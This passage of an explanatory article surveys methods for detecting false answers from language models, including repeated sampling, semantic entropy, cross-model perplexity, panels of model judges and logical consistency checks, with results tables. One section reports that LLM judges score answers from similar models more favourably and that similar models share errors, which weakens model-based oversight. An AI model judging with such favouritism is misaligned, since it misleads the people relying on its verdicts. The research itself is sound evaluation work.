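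Comparing whole paragraphs takes an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may present different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they calculated the entropy of those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

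### Results in newer comparisons

Repeated sampling has done less well in some later tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The detectors based on repetition used five samples at temperature 1. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models. Perplexity, in the last column, needs only one answer because it measures how improbable that answer's tokens were.

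| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT with NLI | Perplexity of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Summaries | 0.52–0.56 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.54–0.64 |
| School maths | 0.51–0.62 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Code | 0.57–0.67 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.54–0.68 |

On question answering, perplexity beat both repetition methods with all four models, so users who can see token probabilities may gain nothing from asking such questions repeatedly.

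*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite for one of the same models, Llama 3.2 3B. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the improbability of a single answer. Both scored 0.69 on a set of medical questions. Across the paper's four small models, semantic entropy scored 0.75–0.88 on trivia and 0.65–0.77 on the medical questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the papers, since Li and colleagues averaged trivia with multiple-choice questions, conversations and questions about a given text. They also used only five samples.

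Methods that compare repeated answers also did poorly in two other tests. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595 and checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT had 0.579. A combination of 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) applied SelfCheckGPT to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the solutions' accuracy, compared with 0.78 on the GPT-3 biographies. For the NLI version, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Part of this drop may be due to the test, because 82% of the solutions were completely wrong, so accuracy varied little.

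### Samples, temperature, comparison method and cost

More samples make an alternative answer more likely to appear. If a model departs from its usual answer on a share q of runs, the chance that k samples all give the usual answer is (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.1, this is 59% with five samples, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. More samples also allow finer distinctions. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so discrete semantic entropy has seven possible values, while ten answers can form 42 combinations.

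The gains from sampling more answers diminish quickly. With ChatGPT as the judge, cutting SelfCheckGPT's samples from 20 to four lowered its correlation with the human scores only from 0.78 to 0.76. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten solutions, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities, so raising T gives less likely tokens more of a chance. The answers hardly vary if T is too low, but if it is too high, the model makes mistakes on questions it would normally get right. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and report that the details of sampling made little difference.

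The best comparison method depends on the task. NLI did much better than BERTScore on GPT-3's biographies, but in Li and colleagues' test on university-level science and maths problems, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.50–0.56 with NLI and 0.59–0.74 with BERTScore. NLI models are trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, so they may be poorly suited to comparing derivations. Two-way entailment is fairly reliable for short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that it judged equivalence correctly for 93% on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA.

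Most of the computation for semantic entropy goes into generating the answers, since one NLI comparison takes less time than generating a single token. SelfCheckGPT with a judge needs more computation. For a passage of eight sentences, about the average in Manakul and colleagues' test, it requires generating 20 more passages and calling the judge 160 times. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, thinks some extra sampling is worthwhile to avoid false output. Li and colleagues found that extra sampling helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code.

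### Confident errors

Repeating a question can't reveal a wrong answer that never changes, as with the model that denied three times that 3691 is prime. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these "self-consistent errors" are in *Too Consistent to Detect*. In their test, the model answers once with no randomness, then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers are equivalent by two-way NLI, and as an inconsistent error if any answer differs in meaning.

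When asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals, a model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium, a mistake that also appears on blogs. On a question about which phase of the moon occurs when the Earth is between the moon and the sun, the repeated answer was a new moon instead of a full moon. The first error may come from false statements in the training data and the second from confusing two related terms, but Tan and colleagues could not confirm either cause without access to the training data.

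They counted both kinds of error for nine sizes of model on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. On SciQ, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. These are the counts for TriviaQA, with the share of errors that were self-consistent:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
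|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The number of self-consistent errors peaked at 8 billion parameters for Llama and 7 billion for Qwen, but their share of all errors rose with every step in size because inconsistent errors disappeared faster. About 70% of the largest models' errors were still inconsistent, so repetition could have exposed most of them. The true share of self-consistent errors may be somewhat higher than the table shows, since an error is counted as inconsistent if the NLI model fails to recognise a single paraphrase.

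Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary and so look more suspect. Detectors that don't compare answers also did worse on self-consistent errors. For instance, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.46–0.63 on these errors, compared with 0.65–0.86 on inconsistent ones.

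Training a raw language model to be a chatbot can make its answers more uniform. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and grouped the answers by shared word pairs. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Entropy is the same for all of these questions, so it can't rank wrong answers above right ones, and its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the share of such questions only to 38%. Grouping answers by embeddings instead put the share at 79%, which may be too high because embeddings can place conflicting answers close together.

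The chat version of Qwen3 14B gave repeated answers that all fell into a single group on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model. The effect was much weaker in other model families, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In a model that Liu followed through its training, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after the model learned from example responses, and to 4.0% after it learned from people's preferences between responses. How useful repetition is therefore depends partly on the model's training, and a user can check this without an answer key by counting how often the repeated answers vary.

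Tan and colleagues' remedy is to use a second model, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. None of the five other models they checked repeated more than 29% of Qwen2.5 7B's. The second model doesn't answer the question. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier, called a probe, estimates from the second model's internal states whether the answer is wrong. Another probe does the same with the first model's internal states. The final score combines the two estimates,

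score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂,

where λ sets the weight of the second model. Simply setting it to 0.5 worked well for every second model they tried. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

This method takes only one pass through the second model, but it requires access to both models' internal states and a set of answers already labelled right or wrong. The labels can come from another task, though the probes are then somewhat less accurate. When Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69–0.79 with the first model alone and 0.79–0.88 with both.

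## Comparing answers from different models

A second model can expose a confident error because models from different developers learn from partly different data and so make partly different mistakes.

Checking whether a model agrees with itself can be a poor substitute for comparing answers from different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems. Agreement among a model's answers was a weak sign that they were right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. This agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

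Tan and colleagues' two-model detector needs labelled answers and access to both models' internal states. Two other methods from 2026 need neither. One uses the second model's token probabilities, and the other uses only the text of the answers.

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana use "generator" for the model that answers and "verifier" for the model that reads its answer. They calculate two measures from the verifier's token probabilities.

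Cross-model perplexity (CMP) combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens into one number:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and p is the verifier's probability. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. If both probabilities were 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong.

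Cross-model entropy (CME) comes from the same pass. It measures how widely the verifier's probabilities are spread at each position and averages the result over the answer:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ln p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where v runs over every token in the verifier's vocabulary.

Perplexity and entropy can differ sharply. In one of Gorbett and Jana's examples, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the verifier, Qwen2.5 7B, assigns that year a low probability. Suppose the year is a single token, and the verifier gives 1941 a probability of 0.98 and 1942 a probability of 0.02. The perplexity is 50, but the entropy is only 0.10 because the verifier strongly favours 1941. If the verifier instead spread its probability evenly across 50 possible years, including 1942, the perplexity would still be 50, but the entropy would be 3.91.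 High perplexity can therefore mean either that the verifier favours another answer or that it favours none. High entropy means only that the verifier is uncertain, so it isn't evidence of a conflict.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, from Gemma 3 270M to Llama 3 8B, in up to 15 pairs per task. In each pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the generator's own token probabilities. The table covers only pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, for which more comparisons are available.

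| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own token entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Asking the verifier whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Generating a second answer and matching the strings | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
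| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The verifier's token probabilities were usually much more informative than its explicit judgment. Asking it whether the answer was correct did little better than guessing on three of the four tasks, though larger models may judge correctness better.

Having the second model answer the question itself did best on three tasks, by a wide margin on GSM8K. A likely reason is that the verifier reads the generator's working before the final number. Once that working contains a mistake, the wrong result may be the most probable continuation. A model that solves the problem from scratch doesn't read that working. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer lowered the mean AUROC on eight pairs from 0.66 to 0.62.

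The second model's accuracy also matters. Qwen2.5 7B solves 90% of the GSM8K problems, and comparing its answers with those of any other model gave an AUROC of at least 0.92. With Llama 3 8B, which solves 61%, the AUROC was 0.82–0.91.

Generating a second answer takes more compute than verifying an existing one, because the model generates an answer token by token, whereas a verifier processes it in one pass. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods that generate text use ten to a hundred times as much compute as theirs. The difference disappears on MMLU because each answer is a single letter. String matching also requires short answers in a fixed format, while perplexity works on any text.

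Perplexity sometimes does worse than guessing. When Mistral 7B answered TriviaQA questions about given passages and Qwen2.5 7B was the verifier, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy on the same answers. The models were almost equally accurate (64% and 65%), and Gorbett and Jana suggest that both lacked the same knowledge.

Wording probably contributed to the failure. If the verifier assigns a high probability to "Britain", it may assign a low one to "the United Kingdom", even though both are right. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness and consider entropy less sensitive to wording. The Mistral results fit this explanation. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to assign lower probabilities to the tokens in its right answers than to those in its wrong ones. Cross-model entropy had an AUROC of 0.77.

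### Total uncertainty

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meaning of whole answers, so their method also works with models that return only text. They sample n answers, r₁ to rₙ, from the model under test and n answers from each of m comparison models. A function s measures how similar two answers are, with 1 for identical meanings. The method then calculates three quantities:

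U_within = 1 − (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ)

U_total = 1 − (1/(m n²)) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, qᵢⱼ)

U_between = U_total − U_within,

where qᵢⱼ is the j-th answer from comparison model i. Hamidieh and colleagues call the within-model part aleatoric uncertainty and the between-model part epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a model answers "1911" twice, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.6 to those of one comparison model and 0.4 to those of another. The average across the two comparison models is 0.5, so the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The within-model part is 0 because the model's own answers are identical, so the between-model part is 0.5. Now suppose the model's answers vary, with an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, but their average similarity to the other models' answers is still 0.5. The total is again 0.5, but the within-model part is now 0.2 and the between-model part is 0.3.

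As the example shows, the model's similarity to itself cancels out when the two parts are added, so total uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between one model's answers and the others'. The split still helps find confident errors, which have a low within-model part and a high between-model part. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher between-model uncertainty than right ones. This is evidence against saving money by consulting other models only when the first model's answers vary.

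Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 100 prompts from each of ten datasets. They compared the within-model uncertainty calculated from ten answers by one model with the total uncertainty calculated from two answers by each of the five, so both measures used ten answers. The table shows the average AUROC across the five models.

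| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (questions that are sometimes ambiguous) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
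| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Total uncertainty did better on every task, but the gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA were small. Two of the largest gains, on CoQA and translation, are uncertain because the models got over 90% of those prompts right, so each AUROC depends on only three to nine wrong answers. The gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA is more reliable, since the models got 29–42% of those questions wrong.

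Comparing answers from different models works better than comparing answers from one model, even when the one model gives more answers. In a separate test on TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave an AUROC of 0.71–0.84, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84–0.93.

The main test compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which often can't distinguish a contradiction from a paraphrase. When Hamidieh and colleagues used an NLI model's entailment probability instead, the AUROC of total uncertainty on TriviaQA rose for all five models, by up to 0.07. Within-model uncertainty hardly changed. The results in the table may therefore understate how well the method works with a better similarity function.

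The evaluation also included two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using total instead of within-model uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to chance.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the between-model part detected errors better on datasets where the models' right answers overlapped more (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). They measured overlap by dividing the number of questions that two models both got right by the number that at least one got right. The method works best when models give the same right answer but different wrong ones. If models have different strengths and only one answers correctly, the others' mistakes make its right answer look suspect. In tasks with many good answers, such as summarising, models can differ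 without any of them being wrong.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, when both wrong | Expected from random wrong choices |
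|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HELM, comparing two models' answers would reveal a conflict on only about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure might be higher for open-ended questions, where a model isn't limited to a few tempting options.

Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Some similarities are hard to predict from public information. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

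Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so they designed a measure, CAPA, that corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, weighted by the probability each model gives to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and give their chosen option a probability of 1. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4), so c_exp is 0.65. If the models agree on 79%, then κ = 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent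 models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

Similarity also biases LLM judges. When nine models judged answers from 39 others without an answer key, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them (an average correlation of 0.84). The correlation weakened but remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). When two models' answers conflict, a judge from the same family as one of them may therefore favour that model.

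Even a large panel can contain little independent evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

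n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. On 29 of these, they all chose the same wrong label, so comparing the labels would have shown no disagreement. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since two-thirds of the pairs came from the groups on which people disagreed moderately or strongly. Still, when the judges all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority vote overall.

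*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a more subjective task, diagnosing students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. On 100 examples, three models' agreement was 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the human diagnoses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Newer models also get some of the same problems wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). A program graded the answers, so faulty reference answers could account for some of the 17. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing them would still reveal a conflict.

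A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In another case, a different pair fails on each of the first three questions, and nobody fails on the fourth. In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair fails together once, but all three fail together only in the first case.

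### Choosing the second model

It is sensible to start by choosing a second model from a different developer, but the benefit is modest. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families. Using a second model from the same family therefore lowers the correlation by 0.16, and using one from another family lowers it by only a further 0.05. Among 15 models current in mid-2026, Chen measured correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

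Accuracy can matter more than family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

F = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Then F, the share of false claims that both models accept, is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers F to 8.2%, but replacing the second model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%, with the correlation still at 0.36.

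The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal states. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family is a poor guide to how well a particular pair will work. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. True-or-false verdicts are a hard test for this approach because two models that are both wrong always agree.

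How much a verifier's accuracy helps depends on the task. In Gorbett and Jana's earlier test, a larger accuracy gap between verifier and generator correlated with better detection on TriviaQA (0.63), where the verifier needs knowledge that the generator lacks. They found no significant relationship on MMLU. The best MMLU pair was Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which are the same size but come from different developers. Qwen detected OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.90.

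A weaker second model can also help. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparison models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection for Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA. Slightly altered copies of the model under test helped less than models from other families.

The best evidence for choosing a second model for a particular task comes from a small sample of questions with known answers. The sample shows how many of the first model's errors each candidate repeats, which agreement alone can't show. Without such a sample, an accurate model from another developer is a reasonable choice, as long as it isn't a modified version of the first. For multiple-choice questions, having a verifier read the answer works about as well as generating a second one. For multi-step problems, the second model should solve the problem without seeing the first model's work.

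If more than two answers can be collected, it is usually better to add models than to ask the same models again. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, *LLMs as a Jury* reports 43% accuracy for the most common of 32 answers from one model, and 70% for a panel of four models that answered once each. In Hamidieh and colleagues' test, error detection improved with each added model, and most of the gain typically came from adding the third. Running several models on one graphics processor is slower than running one, because each has to be loaded in turn. Two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. With a separate processor for each model, the five took about 78 seconds.

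## Comparing answers to logically related questions

Asking a model logically related questions can sometimes reveal an error that comparing models would miss because they all make it. If the model's answers break a rule that the true answers must follow, at least one of them is wrong, even if every other model gives the same answers.

The simplest rule is invariance, which requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability, for example when asking whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035. Monotonicity means that answers may move in only one direction, so a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2036 can't be slower than the forecast for 2028. The negation rule requires the probabilities of an event happening and not happening to add up to 1, as with women holding more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035.

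Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error. As a result, they miss errors that a looser rule might catch.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have used this idea since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result should be 49.

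Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules for language tasks from 44 papers. They ran 36 of them on GPT-4 and two open models in about 560,000 tests, and the models violated the rule in 18% of them. They inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the question. For example, a program that should have introduced a small misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul".

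The datasets had answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also count the errors that the rules missed. The answer to the original question was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the rules exposed only about a quarter of these errors. This is probably because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the altered version wrong in the same way. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the answers still violated the rule. Cho and colleagues count these cases as faults that the answer key missed, since the answer to the altered question was probably wrong. Given the rate of false alarms, many of these cases may not be faults.

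### Chess engines and early language models

Rotating or reflecting a chess board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Even a beginner can see this.

Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such boards at random and had Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human, evaluate rotated and mirrored versions of each. The evaluations, which run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), differed between versions by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of the boards, by more than 0.25 on 0.6% and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%.

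Boards like these are rare in real games, which may make Leela look less consistent than it is in practice. When the researchers swapped the two sides in 400,000 positions from a database of games, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01% of cases. But the rare failures can be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, after which its estimate fell to 0%.

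Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. To find failures faster, Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the boards on which Leela is least consistent. It found up to nine times as many large failures, raising the share of boards with a difference above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%. But the share with a difference above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%.

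The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves far more often. The sum of GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 11% of pairs, and 59% of its sets of conditional forecasts strongly violated Bayes' rule. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 Turbo denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

### Arbitrage between forecasts

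Fluri and colleagues wrote or checked many of their questions by hand and used a different measure of violations for each rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated most of this work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Their program collects yes-or-no questions from prediction websites and news articles. From two questions P and Q, GPT-4o writes related ones, such as "not P", "P and Q" and "Q, given P". It also rates how relevant P and Q are to each other, to avoid combining unrelated questions, such as one about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further model call rejects sets of questions that lack the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answers each question separately, and the program applies ten checks to the answers.

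To put all the checks on one scale, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. If these probabilities are used as prices for bets that pay 1.00 when the candidate wins, a trader who sells one bet on each candidate takes in 1.20. At most one candidate can win, so the trader pays out at most 1.00 and keeps at least 0.20.

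If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this without limit. The measure therefore assumes a market in which each trade moves the price. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the election example, the trader does best by moving both prices to 50%. When one candidate wins and the other loses, the profit is

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04.

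This guaranteed profit is the inconsistency score. A set of forecasts fails a check if its score is at least 0.01, roughly the profit when the candidates get 50% and 60%. The same gap produces a higher score when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. If an event gets 89% and its negation gets 1%, the total is ten percentage points away from 100%, as it is with 50% and 60%, but the score is 0.057 instead of 0.010.

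By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction websites. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports that most models reliably handle mutually exclusive and nested events. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies in a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. The mean squared error on pairs of opposite questions was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.2. Their forecaster answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

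### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

People who can't check a model's answers may also want to know whether more consistent models are more accurate overall. Paleka and colleagues tested this on events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage score and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

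| Check | Rule | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
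| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paraphrase and negation checks, which apply almost anywhere, predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions. All the correlations are also uncertain because they come from only about a dozen forecasters. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy. The models' error rates on MMLU, which involves no forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below the arbitrage score's 0.62 and 0.49. A second inconsistency measure, which uses statistical tests, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

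Oesterheld looked for the same relationship in philosophy, where an answer key may never exist. The experiment, described in a post on the forum LessWrong, uses *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains short texts defending a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can judge an argument about free will or ethics more reliably than they can settle the question itself.

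Oesterheld had models lightly reword critiques, approved 398 of the rewrites by hand, and asked each model under test to rate both versions 20 to 40 times. He measured inconsistency as the squared difference between the two average ratings, corrected for sampling noise and divided by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Without this division, a model that gave every critique nearly the same rating would look consistent. He measured accuracy by how well the model's ranking of critiques matched an expert's.

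Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking error was 0.38 without one extremely inconsistent model and 0.19 with it. A commenter who had studied similar questions objected that consistency rises with general ability, which would produce a correlation by itself. A second test partly addresses this objection because it uses only GPT-5 Nano, with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in consistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. With Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was only 0.03.

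*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases for larger models, but −0.51 for smaller ones. Some of the weakest models repeated the same wrong answer however the question was worded. Consistency scores are therefore most informative for comparing models of similar ability, or different prompts for one model.

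### How much setup remains

Some rules cover far more tasks than others.

| Rule | Where it applies | What someone has to supply |
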